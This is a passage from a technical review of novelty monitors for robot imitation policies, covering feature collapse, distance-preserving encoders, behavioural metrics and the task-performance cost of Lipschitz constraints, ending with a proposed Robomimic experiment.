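The monitor can also use its own frozen encoder instead of the policy's features, so that it does not lose differences just because the policy has learned to discard them. Its stored features stay valid when the engineer retrains the policy, whereas Keller and colleagues have to recompute theirs after every update. The engineer could give a small separate encoder residual connections and spectral normalization to preserve distances to some extent without changing the policy. None of these studies tests that combination.

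A separate encoder adds computing time and may respond to scenery that the policy handles well. An image encoder also receives neither the instruction nor the reported gripper position, so it would miss both blind spots discussed above unless the engineer added other checks. General training doesn't guarantee that an encoder will be sensitive to small differences either. DINOv2, for example, was poor at detecting new classes within a familiar domain.

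Results also depend heavily on the choice of encoder. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning on frozen features from pretrained encoders, then changed the appearance of the surroundings. At the first level of change, the success rate was 0.72 with DINOv2, at most 0.47 with I-JEPA and at most 0.35 with MAE. This ranking may not hold for monitors, because an encoder may support robust control by responding less to appearance.

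A policy's own features can also contain task information that a general encoder lacks. In *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), a verifier chose among candidate actions using a model that predicted future features. With SmolVLA's features, the robot succeeded in 97% of trials on one set of tasks and 71% on a longer set, compared with 88% and 45% with DINOv2 features. However, the experiment tested choosing actions, and a monitor might benefit from the details that SmolVLA's features leave out.

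If robot training leaves the vision encoder frozen, the policy still contains the original general encoder. A raw camera score then has much of the independence of a score from a separate encoder and takes almost no extra computation. If robot training changes the vision encoder, the engineer can keep a copy of the original for the monitor.

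## Which distances matter for a robot

A monitor with its own encoder avoids the policy's blind spots, but its engineer still has to decide which scenes should count as far apart. The bi-Lipschitz constraint doesn't specify how to measure distance between inputs, and Liu and colleagues require only that the measure be meaningful. Spectral normalization, however, limits how much each layer can stretch the Euclidean distance between its inputs, and for an image, the first layer's inputs are pixel values.

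### Distance between pixels

Take an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lamp brightens every pixel by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10 .$$

Now suppose a small object of 20 white pixels moves to a fresh spot on a black background. Twenty pixels go dark and twenty others light up, so the distance is

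$$\sqrt{40 \times 1^2} \approx 6.3 .$$

The first change is larger in pixel distance, but only the second calls for a different action. Pixel distance also stops growing once the object's old and new positions no longer overlap, so moving the object 5 cm can produce as large a distance as moving it 50 cm.

A tight bi-Lipschitz constraint would preserve this ranking in the features. The lighting change must move them by at least $10L_1$, and the object's motion can move them by at most $6.3L_2$. If $L_2/L_1$ is below about 1.6, the lighting change must therefore move the features more than the object's motion does. A looser constraint allows training to reverse the order but doesn't guarantee it.

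### What residual networks preserve

Downsampling forces a network to give some different images the same features. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for a weaker property that could explain why constrained image networks detect novelty well. Its answer depends on spatial frequency, or how finely brightness varies across an image. A uniform lighting change has a frequency of zero, while thin stripes have a high frequency.

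A downsampled image can still represent coarse patterns, but the finest ones either disappear or turn into false coarse patterns. The residual blocks between the downsampling steps might still cancel a coarse difference. Smith and colleagues argue that they won't if the difference between the two images has more energy at low frequencies than in any other band of the same width. Convolutions rescale each frequency separately, whereas the ReLU activation mixes frequencies and so tends to spread energy out of the dominant band. If the learned branch also stretches distances by a factor below 1, it shrinks the low-frequency difference and cannot cancel all of it. Writing $H$ for a filter that keeps only low frequencies and $b$ for the residual block, they conclude that

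$$L\,\lVert H(x)-H(x')\rVert \le \lVert H(b(x))-H(b(x'))\rVert \quad\text{for some } L>0 .$$

They tested this on small Wide ResNets. On pictures of clothing, the low-frequency condition held for 86% of the input images but for only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the network. The conclusion held more often than the condition. With stretching limits below 1, the branch shrank the low-frequency distance in every case tested, and with looser limits it did so at least 85% of the time in each block. A network without spectral normalization did about as well as networks with limits of 6 or 9, so the result is stronger evidence for residual connections than for the constraint.

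The property can also fail on images chosen to break it. Smith and colleagues built such images by taking many small steps that each barely changed the features, until the image was far from the original in pixels. This worked even with coarse changes. Blurring the feature maps after every block prevented the failure for coarse changes but greatly reduced accuracy.

In the example, suppose we replace each pixel with the average of its 20-by-20 block, as a crude stand-in for keeping low frequencies. The lighting distance is still 10. Moving the object now gives a distance of about 1.4 if the object moves from one block to another, and zero if it stays within the same block. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the lamp and weakest for the object. A network can still keep the object by converting fine detail into a coarse signal before downsampling. A policy that has to grasp the object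 will probably learn to do this, but then the network keeps the object because the task requires it, and the constraint contributes little.

### Distance between physical states

An engineer could instead compare the positions of the objects and the robot. Lighting then has no effect, and moving something farther increases the distance. But the distance also depends on where positions are measured from. Suppose the cup and the gripper both start 50 cm farther along the table than in any demonstration. The scene is far outside the data when measured from the robot's base, but may match a demonstration exactly when measured from the gripper.

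Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, use this to help policies generalise. They trained policies on lists of positions and orientations, either in fixed coordinates or relative to the gripper. A further version moves any object farther than $\lambda$ from the gripper to a distance of exactly $\lambda$ in the same direction:

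$$p \;\mapsto\; \lambda\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert} \quad\text{if } \lVert p\rVert \ge \lambda .$$

With $\lambda = 20$ cm, cups 60 cm and 90 cm away in the same direction are represented identically. In three simulated tasks and a real pushing task, the choice of coordinates strongly affected how well policies performed from unfamiliar starting positions. Doshi and colleagues warn that too small a $\lambda$ removes information the demonstrator used.

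Choosing which distances to use requires more caution for a monitor than for a policy. Positions measured relative to the gripper don't show that a cup is at the edge of the arm's reach. A list of positions also covers only the objects the engineer thought to include, so it would omit an unexpected iron on a towel. Equal distances can also have very different consequences, since a 5 mm error hardly matters in open space but can make a peg insertion fail.

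### Distance between consequences

Behavioural distances compare what can happen next. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance, which in a common form is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\lvert R(s,a)-R(s',a)\rvert + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a);\,d\big)\Big].$$

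Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ compares the two distributions over next states using $d$ itself, so the definition of $d$ is recursive. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the definition to continuous states and proves that the distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

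Two scenes that differ only in lighting have a distance of zero. If the object is moved so that the same reach earns a reward of 1 in one scene and 0 in the other, the distance is 0.1 with $c=0.9$. If that difference comes 50 steps later, the distance is about 0.0005. A monitor using this distance could therefore miss a change with serious but delayed consequences unless $c$ is close to 1.

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) train an encoder so that distances between features match an estimate of the bisimulation distance for the current policy. They write, "Pixels can change, but bisimilarity will stay the same." In a simulated highway drive, a car using their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), travelled 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for one trained without the extra objective.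 They note that features learned for walking would not transfer to picking up objects, because the encoder would discard information about the objects. A monitor using those features would also lack that information.

Behaviour cloning has no rewards, but it does have expert actions. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward difference with the difference between the best actions in the two states:

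$$d^*(x,y) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\,W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid x),\,P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid y)\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\gamma$ weights the future. They argue that rewards can separate states that need the same actions and merge states that need different ones. Their test was a game in which a block must jump at a precise distance from an obstacle, whatever the height of the floor. They trained on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested on the other 268. When the training combinations were spread widely, their method with random image alterations solved 87.0% of the test combinations. The alterations alone solved 50.7%, and adding a reward-based distance to them lowered this to 41.4%.

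The encoder should ignore floor height and respond to obstacle position. Qi and colleagues studied control-oriented clustering, which has the same goal. But Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that computing $d^*$ for a new environment requires knowing the best actions there. A monitor faces the same difficulty because no demonstration shows what to do about an iron on the towel. An encoder trained on this distance can therefore only extrapolate from the scenes it has seen.

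Dropping rewards altogether creates another problem. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, train a small encoder on top of frozen DINOv2 features for a world model, a network that predicts the features that will follow an action. For two observations with features $w$ and $w'$, their loss is

$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $T$ predicts the next features. If the encoder gives every image the same features, both distances are zero and so is the loss. The prediction loss can also be zero, since constant features are easy to predict. This training would therefore reward complete feature collapse. Toso and colleagues recognise the danger and add a term that keeps the features varied. Their model planned more reliably than one using the original features when the background changed in a maze and a pushing task, but the added term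 determines much of what the encoder keeps apart.

Some reward-free methods base their distances on what the robot can control. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), for example, uses a distance that captures how actions affect the scene over time.

These distance losses may do little by themselves. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods across 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently performed worst, while two methods without a distance loss did well. When Luo and colleagues trained an encoder separately with only the chosen loss, the distance loss did little to help it filter out distractions. Normalising the features helped most methods, and predicting future features was crucial to the best performer on tasks without images.

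### Keeping predictions sensitive to actions

Distances between consequences also fail if the model predicts the same consequence for different actions. Yu, Li and colleagues found this problem in world models that robots use to reject unfamiliar actions (*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, 2026). The model predicts the next features $F(z,u)$ from the current features $z$ and a control input $u$, and a monitor scores how unusual the prediction is. If $F$ hardly responds to $u$, an untried action produces a familiar-looking prediction. This resembles feature collapse, except that the model merges actions instead of images.

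Yu and colleagues' first example is a simulated car steering around an obstacle, trained only on drives without collisions. The training data contain many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because only some steering is safe. The model therefore learns little about what other steering would do. When they moved the steering away from the demonstrated values, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold throughout the range they tested.

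They prove when this must happen. Suppose a control input lies at distance $d$ from a demonstrated one. The true next features change by at least $md$, but the predicted ones change by at most $L_F d$, with $L_F < m$. The novelty score changes at most $K$ times as fast as the prediction, and the demonstrated input scores $\gamma$ below the threshold. If the model's error at the demonstrated input is $\varepsilon_0$, the monitor accepts every nearby input with

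$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F} < d \le \frac{\gamma}{K L_F},$$

even though the prediction is wrong by more than $E$. With $m=1$, $L_F=0.1$, $K=1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_0=0$, the monitor accepts inputs at distances between 0.33 and 0.5 although the error exceeds 0.3.

The remedy is a penalty for responding too weakly:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb E_{\bar{\mathbb D}}\left[\max\!\left(0,\; g - \left\lVert \frac{\partial F(z,u)}{\partial u}\right\rVert_F^2\right)\right].$$

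The squared norm adds up how strongly each predicted feature responds to each control input. With a target of $g=8$, a squared norm of 3 gives a penalty of 5, and anything above 8 gives no penalty. The average covers only $\bar{\mathbb D}$, the part of the training data with the closest neighbours in feature space, because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could amplify errors. For the car, $\bar{\mathbb D}$ was 30% of the training data. Yu and colleagues add the penalty to the usual training loss with a weight of 0.4 for the car and 0.2 in their other experiments.

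They then let a random controller steer and used the monitor to replace actions that looked unfamiliar. The table shows the share of trials without a collision, out of 200 for the simulated car and 50 for a real four-legged robot. The flow score comes from a network trained to turn familiar predictions into random noise, and the ensemble score measures disagreement among ten predictors.

| Score | Car, ordinary model | Car, with penalty | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with penalty |
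|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With the policy and monitor both trained inside the world model, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7%. Unfinished attempts rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the total share of unsuccessful trials fell only from 13.1% to 10.0%. Raising the target to $g=12$ increased failures to 12.8%, more than without the penalty.

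Applying the penalty to all of the car's training data gave smaller gains than applying it to the best-supported 30%. Training the model to recover the demonstrated action from successive features also worked less well, probably because a model can do this without responding to new actions.

The penalty acts on the world model's predictions, so it would not help a policy's encoder detect a spatula. It also sums the response over all control directions, so a strong response to one direction can hide a weak response to another. Yu and colleagues say that changes in the images remain a separate problem. An engineer could try a similar penalty on an encoder by moving an object slightly in a simulator and penalising features that barely change, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

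### Changing the image while the state stays fixed

A simulator can separate appearance from physical state because it can alter the image without moving anything. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* does this with a version of OpenVLA trained on household tasks. Each altered episode has the same starting simulator state, instruction and success rule as an unaltered one. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the number of successful episodes from 57 to 17 out of 100.

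The physical distance between the covered and uncovered scenes is zero at the start, and so is the bisimulation distance, because every action would have the same result in both. The policy still does much worse in the covered scene. Behavioural distances normally assume that an observation contains enough information to identify the state, and the rectangle breaks that assumption. A monitor therefore also has to detect when the robot can no longer see what it needs.

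The policy failed in none of 100 episodes when the image's colours were rescaled, but in 43 of 100 with unaltered images. The colour result is hard to reconcile with that baseline and needs repeating before it is taken as evidence that colour changes are harmless.

Once the policy acts on an altered image, its movements change and the physical states diverge. To measure the effect of appearance alone, an engineer can compare features on the first frame, or replay a recorded episode and alter each frame. The opposite test keeps the lighting, textures and camera fixed and moves an object. Luo and colleagues' denoising factor combines the two kinds of measurement:

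$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}} .$$

Pos is the average distance between the features of two images of the same state with different distractions, and Neg is the average distance for randomly chosen pairs of images. If these distances are 2 and 6, the factor is 0.5. Applying the same ratio to the pixel distances in the lamp example gives −0.23, which is negative because the lamp changes the image more than the object's motion does.

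A high factor suits a policy that should ignore distractions, but it doesn't show whether a monitor detects the changes that cause failure. For example, Keller and colleagues' action score was about equally sensitive to dimmer light and to a displaced target, so an engineer could not tell from a high score alone which had happened.

### What would refute each view

Supporters of distance-preserving networks need to show that the constraint helps detect changes that matter to the robot. They can test this by training the same architecture with and without the constraint, then comparing the AUROC for separating harmful changes, such as a displaced part, from both familiar scenes and harmless lighting changes. If the constraint does not raise the AUROC, it has failed, even if it improves detection of unrelated images.

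An auxiliary objective should be judged by whether it helps the encoder detect changes that appear neither in the demonstrations nor in any images added for the extra loss. If the retrained encoder detects these changes no better than the original, the approach has failed, even if effective rank or success rate improves.

If the encoder's invariance is useful, the policy should work as well in scenes that the encoder has merged with familiar ones as it does in the familiar ones. To test this, an engineer can search a simulator for altered scenes whose features lie as close to the demonstrations as those of ordinary scenes do, and run the policy in a random sample of them. If it fails there more often than in familiar scenes, the encoder has discarded something the robot needed. If it succeeds in all of 59 trials, the failure rate in scenes of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. This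 result applies only to the kinds of change the engineer simulated.

Leaving the policy unchanged works only if its existing features distinguish harmful scenes from familiar ones. One poor novelty score doesn't prove that they fail to, but the classifier test described earlier would give stronger evidence. That test trains increasingly flexible classifiers on the unaveraged features to recognise a harmful change, then evaluates them on new scenes. If they all stay at chance while the same classifiers succeed when trained on a general encoder's features, the policy's features have probably lost the information needed to recognise the change.

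## What the constraints cost in task performance

A constraint that improves novelty detection isn't worth using if it makes the robot fail at its task more often. Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost, and most of the evidence comes from studies that limit how much a network can stretch the differences between inputs, with the aim of making movement smooth or stable. This upper limit doesn't prevent feature collapse, which happens when the network shrinks those differences too much. The studies therefore give useful evidence about how an upper limit affects task performance, but very little about the effect of a lower limit, which would restrict shrinking.

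### Why a cost is plausible

Suppose a gripper command of −1 means open and +1 means closed, and the policy has to switch from one to the other within the last 2 mm of the approach. Its output then needs a slope of

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{0.002\ \text{m}} = 1{,}000\ \text{per metre}.$$

The policy's slope is at most the encoder's largest stretching factor times that of the action head, which computes actions from features. If the encoder turns a metre of movement into at most 3 units of feature distance, the 2 mm become at most 0.006 units, and the head needs a slope of about 333. An unconstrained head can learn this, but it will also magnify any error in the features. If the engineer limits the slope of the whole policy to 100 per metre, the command takes at least 20 mm to switch with any head, so the gripper starts closing far too early or finishes far too late.

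A limit on the encoder alone is much less restrictive than a limit on the whole policy. Studies of smooth control mostly limit the whole policy or its output, so they may overstate how much a distance-preserving encoder would reduce task performance.

How restrictive the limit is also depends on the scale of the inputs. Measuring the gripper's position in millimetres instead of metres reduces the required slope from 1,000 to 1. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) shows the same effect with a small classifier separating two interlocking crescents of points. The classifier fitted the data badly with a limit of 1, and much better when the limit was raised to 10 or the data was scaled up.

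For a camera, the required slope depends on how much the image changes. Suppose the 2 mm shift moves an edge 20 pixels long by half a pixel. At full contrast, each of the 20 pixels changes by 0.5, so the image changes by $\sqrt{20 \times 0.5^2} \approx 2.2$ and the required slope is 0.9. If the object is nearly the same grey as the table, with a tenth of the contrast, the image changes by 0.22 and the required slope is 9.

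The lower limit affects performance differently, by forcing the encoder to pass on details that the task doesn't need. Sensor noise that changes each of 10,000 pixels by about 0.01 moves the image by about 1, over four times as far as the low-contrast edge does. An encoder that preserved all distances equally would keep that ratio. The head could still pick out the edge, because the noise in any single direction is only about 0.01, but it would have to learn the right direction from the demonstrations.

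Learning to ignore irrelevant features takes data. If a linear head fits $N$ independent examples with $d$ Gaussian features, and the expert's actions have noise variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error on new examples is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{N-d-1}\right).$$

With 100 examples, the error is $1.11\,\sigma^2$ for 10 features and $2.54\,\sigma^2$ for 60, even if the extra 50 don't affect the action. Weight decay or more demonstrations would reduce this increase.

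Training may also slow down, since spectral normalization scales a layer back whenever an update makes it too steep.

The gripper needs a steep response over 2 mm of its approach and an almost flat one over the rest. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a single global limit on steepness can't suit every region of the input space and may rule out the best policy. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) explains that researchers turned to local limits, which can vary with the robot's state, because global ones made policies less expressive.

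Constraining a network only near its training data suits control better than novelty detection. In Rosca's crescents example, a gradient penalty smoothed the classifier mainly around the training data, while spectral normalization affected much of the input space. Rosca argues that constraining a network where there are no data restricts it needlessly. But a monitor has to detect inputs from those regions, so a guarantee for novel scenes requires the broader constraint, which reduces task performance more.

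### A humanoid that walks more smoothly but tracks less accurately

In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained a 100 kg humanoid robot to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy takes 49 numbers as input, such as joint positions and the commanded speed, and sets the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Simulated motors can follow abrupt changes in torque that real ones can't, so an unconstrained policy may shake the real robot.

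They divided every weight matrix by its spectral norm, which limits the network's slope to 1, and multiplied the last layer by a coefficient that sets the final limit. They compared this with two other remedies. One changes the reward to penalise abrupt movement, and the other penalises the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities with respect to its input.

The table shows results in simulation and on the real robot with a coefficient of 0.2. "Torque change" is the average change between consecutive commands, and "error" is the squared difference between the commanded and actual speeds. Lower is better for both.

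| Method | Torque change, simulation | Error, simulation | Torque change, walking forward | Error, walking forward | Torque change, turning | Error, turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.4 | 0.0037 | Failed to walk | Failed to walk | Failed to walk | Failed to walk |
| Reward penalties | 18.3 | 0.0040 | 13.7 | 0.0181 | 10.7 | 0.0120 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.8 | 0.0042 | 16.3 | 0.0155 | 4.5 | 0.0062 |
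| Spectral normalization | 9.3 | 0.0039 | 7.4 | 0.0315 | 3.5 | 0.0154 |

In simulation, spectral normalization cut the torque change by two thirds and barely affected tracking. On the real robot, its tracking error was at least twice that of the gradient penalty in both tests. If all the error in forward walking came from forward speed, the robot typically missed the commanded 0.25 m/s by about 0.18 m/s. The averages come from five-second tests and vary widely, so the ratios are uncertain. The results still suggest that an engineer who measures tracking only in simulation could miss most of the loss in accuracy.

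The constraint was still worth having, because the unconstrained policy vibrated and could not walk on the real robot. Shin and colleagues don't report success rates, so it's unclear how often each constrained policy would fall.

The limit had to be chosen carefully. At a coefficient of 1.0, the simulated torque change was 21.3 and the movements were noticeably jittery. At 0.1, half the best value, the policy failed to learn. Shin and colleagues suggest that a very low limit restricts the policy's exploration too much.

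None of this tests distance preservation. The policy has two hidden layers and no residual connections, so nothing stops it from mapping different inputs to the same features. It also has no camera, so it never had to handle the visual detail that a lower limit on feature distances would preserve.

### Earlier results in reinforcement learning

Spectral normalization improved game-playing agents several years earlier, as long as researchers applied it sparingly. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu et al., 2021) applied it to value networks, which predict the future reward of each action. The agents played 54 Atari games, scored so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. Normalizing only the layer before the output raised one agent's average from 358 to 720 and its median from 119 to 178. It raised a stronger agent's average from 779 to 1,073,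 above the 855 of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the learning algorithm.

Holding every layer to a limit of 1 could instead make performance much worse. Rosca, who also worked on the Atari study, explains that the expected reward can depend on a few pixels, such as those showing where the ball and paddle are in Pong. As in the gripper problem, two nearly identical images need very different outputs. In simplified versions of the games, a network with all three layers constrained performed well once Gogianu and colleagues raised the limit on each layer.

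They also tested whether smoothness caused the gains. Across four games, the rank correlation between smoothness and peak performance was only 0.13 to 0.45. They then left the network unconstrained and divided its gradients by the spectral norms before each update. This recovered the gains, so the benefit seems to come mainly from better-sized training steps. Dividing by the norms of all the hidden layers also helped, even though networks with spectral normalization on all those layers failed to train. This suggests that restricting what the network can compute causes the damage and isn't needed for the benefit.

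On ten Atari games, the ordinary agent's features occupied fewer dimensions as training went on, while the normalized agents' features kept more of them. An upper limit may therefore help to reduce feature collapse in practice, even though it doesn't guarantee a lower limit. But the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to novelty detection, which Gogianu and colleagues did not test.

*Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2022) found similar benefits for teams of agents that rarely receive rewards. Normalizing one layer of the critic, the network that estimates future reward, made learning slightly faster in a simulated warehouse and improved final results in some StarCraft battles. The critic only guides training, so these results are not direct evidence about constraining the network that chooses actions.

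### Imitation policies with an upper limit

In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used behaviour cloning, so their policies are closer to the ones that feature monitors are used on. They trained the policies on 100 recorded expert runs in each of four simulated tasks, with a penalty whenever the product of the layers' limits exceeded a target. They then added noise to the policies' observations, including noise from a second network trained to disturb the policies' actions as much as possible.

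| Task | Limit | Reward without noise, ordinary | Reward without noise, constrained | Worst-case reward, ordinary | Worst-case reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Two-legged walker | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| Balancing a pole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

Without noise, the constraint reduced the reward by at most about 2%, well within the variation between episodes. In the worst case, it raised the reward by between 11% and 63%. A good upper limit can therefore barely reduce the reward in noise-free conditions, but the right value differed tenfold between tasks, and limits that were too low did reduce the noise-free reward.

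These limits are too loose to guarantee much. In the pole task, a network limit of 10 translates into a limit of 20 on how fast the action probabilities can change, measured by total variation, a distance between probability distributions. For noise of size 0.1, the theory therefore allows a change of up to 2, which restricts nothing because total variation never exceeds 1. The guarantee can't explain the robustness that Wu and colleagues observed, which must come from how the trained network behaves. Published distance-preserving classifiers have the same weakness.

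The policies in this study also take lists of positions and speeds as input, so the result doesn't show how much a constraint lowers task performance when the encoder has to find a small object in an image.

Diffusion policies provide some evidence with images, but for a different kind of limit. Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, penalise the denoising process so that samples starting from different noise move closer together. If $a^1$ and $a^2$ are two partly refined actions for the same observation, full contraction would mean

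$$\lVert a^1_t-a^2_t\rVert \le C e^{-\eta t}\,\lVert a^1_0-a^2_0\rVert ,$$

where $t$ measures progress through denoising and $\eta$ is the rate of contraction. With $C=1$ and $\eta=3$, the two samples end up a twentieth as far apart as they began at $t=1$. This dampens errors in the denoising steps.

In Abyaneh and colleagues' closest comparison of two U-Net policies, average success over eight simulated tests was 90% with the penalty and 88% without it. With camera images as input, the policy with the penalty succeeded more often on a long two-armed task (75% against 68%) but less often at fitting a square nut onto a peg (82% against 88%). The gripper example would lead us to expect a loss on a precise task like this. But results vary a lot between training runs, and the policy with the penalty did slightly better on the same nut task when it used position data. Abyaneh and colleagues also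 tuned the strength of the penalty, and they warn that a poor choice can harm the policy.

The penalty limits how much the final action depends on the starting noise. The policy can still respond sharply, or not at all, to a change in the scene, so the penalty neither causes nor prevents feature collapse. It could still affect monitoring, because some monitors, such as the one by Römer and colleagues, treat widely varying sampled actions as a warning sign, and contraction reduces that variation.

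*STEP* (2026) calculates upper limits for pretrained diffusion policies and finds them finite but relatively large, so existing policies seem to be far from any tight limit. For VLAs, *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) encourages the actions to follow smooth curves. Its regularized policy moved more smoothly than π0.5 and failed less often, so smoother motion doesn't have to lower the success rate. However, this method puts no limit on the encoder.

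### Two constraints on the encoder itself

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) trains an encoder to infer how a robot responds to its commands from a short window of its recent movement, so that the policy can adapt to unfamiliar dynamics. On a simulated walker, the study compared its own method with a standard autoencoder and a spectrally normalized encoder. The normalized encoder was the smoothest of the three, but adaptation got worse. The study attributes this to the constraint being too rigid for the encoder to organise its features meaningfully.

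This result is a warning for engineers who want to constrain a policy's encoder, but it applies narrowly. The encoder takes movements as input rather than images, and the study measured adaptation rather than novelty detection. The study's smoothness measure also captures only how much the encoder stretches small changes, not how much it shrinks others.

*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) describes a penalty that acts in both directions:

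$$R_{\text{orth}} = \mathbb E_x\,\big\lVert I - J(x)J(x)^\top\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's features with respect to its input. The penalty is zero when the features respond with a strength of exactly one in as many independent input directions as there are features. An encoder that gives every input the same features has $J=0$ and pays the maximum price for not responding.

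Like DUQ's gradient penalty, it still allows an encoder to ignore some input changes completely, and it guarantees nothing about novel scenes. For example, an encoder that maps $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ to $(x_1,x_2)$ has a penalty of zero.

### Training time, running time and retraining

Spectral normalization adds little computation. The method used by Gogianu and colleagues adds two matrix-vector products per normalized layer to each training pass and none after training. For a fully connected layer and a batch of 64 examples, ordinary training needs about 192 such products, so the increase is roughly 1%. This is reasonably close to the 3% that DUE adds.

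Penalties on derivatives use more memory and training time, because training has to differentiate a derivative. On the humanoid, the gradient penalty used 18.98 GB of graphics memory, compared with 12.08 GB for spectral normalization. Shin and colleagues used the saved memory to double the number of parallel simulations, which improved training. The contraction penalty increased training time for the U-Net policy by about 10%, from 8,210 to 9,056 seconds per 100,000 steps.

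| Remedy | Must the engineer retrain the policy? | Extra training cost | Extra cost while the robot runs, apart from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Yes | A few per cent | None |
| Gradient penalty | Yes | Much more memory | None |
| Alignment with a frozen teacher | Yes | The teacher processes each training image | None |
| Pretraining for clusters | Yes | Little extra training, but needs pose labels | None |
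| Scoring existing features | No | One pass through the demonstrations | None |
| Separate encoder for the monitor | No | One pass through the demonstrations | A second encoder |

Clustering aims at better control, but every other remedy also needs a novelty score to detect anything, and some scores need much more memory and computation as the data grow. The kernel matrix that Keller and colleagues need for their Gaussian-process variance takes 0.4 GB at 32-bit precision for 10,000 observations. For 100,000, it takes 40 GB, and the main calculation takes a thousand times as long. They suggest sparse approximations but have not tested how these affect the scores. A Mahalanobis distance avoids this growth because the size of its covariance matrix depends only on the number of features.

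The testing that follows retraining is often the larger burden. A retrained policy may fail in different places, so the engineer has to measure its success rate again. If both versions succeed about 80% of the time, it takes around 490 trials of each to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The engineer must also recompute the stored features and set a new alarm threshold. Lyu and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor avoids this work because it leaves the VLA frozen. This is a strong practical reason to try scoring the existing features first when a policy already works on an expensive robot.

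An engineer about to train a new policy has to do this testing anyway, so a constraint is easier to justify in that case, at least for a small residual encoder.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained the same imitation policy with and without a distance-preserving encoder and then measured both task success and novelty detection, though such an experiment would be affordable. An engineer therefore has to use policies constrained for other reasons to guess how much task success would drop, and image classifiers to guess how much novelty detection would improve.

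The comparison would use three simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, which Abyaneh and colleagues also used. Picking up a can tolerates small errors, fitting a nut onto a peg requires precision, and passing an object between two arms takes many steps. All the policies would learn from the same demonstrations, using camera images and an unconstrained diffusion head. Because the head could still produce steep responses, any loss of success would come from the encoder.

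**Constraint strengths.** The experiment would compare seven encoders trained from scratch, each with eight residual blocks. One would be an ordinary network, and another would add the architectural changes that distance preservation needs, such as averaging instead of skipping pixels when downsampling, but no spectral normalization. The other five would also limit the Lipschitz constant of each residual branch, including its normalization layers, to 6, 3, 1, 0.5 or 0.1. Only the limits of 0.5 and 0.1 rule out collapse within the residual blocks. Across all eight blocks, the upper bound on distances is 6,561 times the lower bound at 0.5 and 5 times at 0.1. Downsampling can still lose information at any setting, so the researchers should also measure how far the features move when they edit an object into an image.

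**Shifts.** The researchers should choose the changes before training and apply each at several strengths:

- dimmer light, a new table texture and an unfamiliar object outside the robot's path
- a target beyond the range of the demonstrations, a nut of the wrong size and an obstacle in the robot's path
- a partly blocked camera

Researchers should then run the ordinary policy to find out which changes are harmful, because some texture changes may make it fail and some displaced targets may not. They would test every encoder on the same harmful and harmless scenes and record which scenes each policy fails in.

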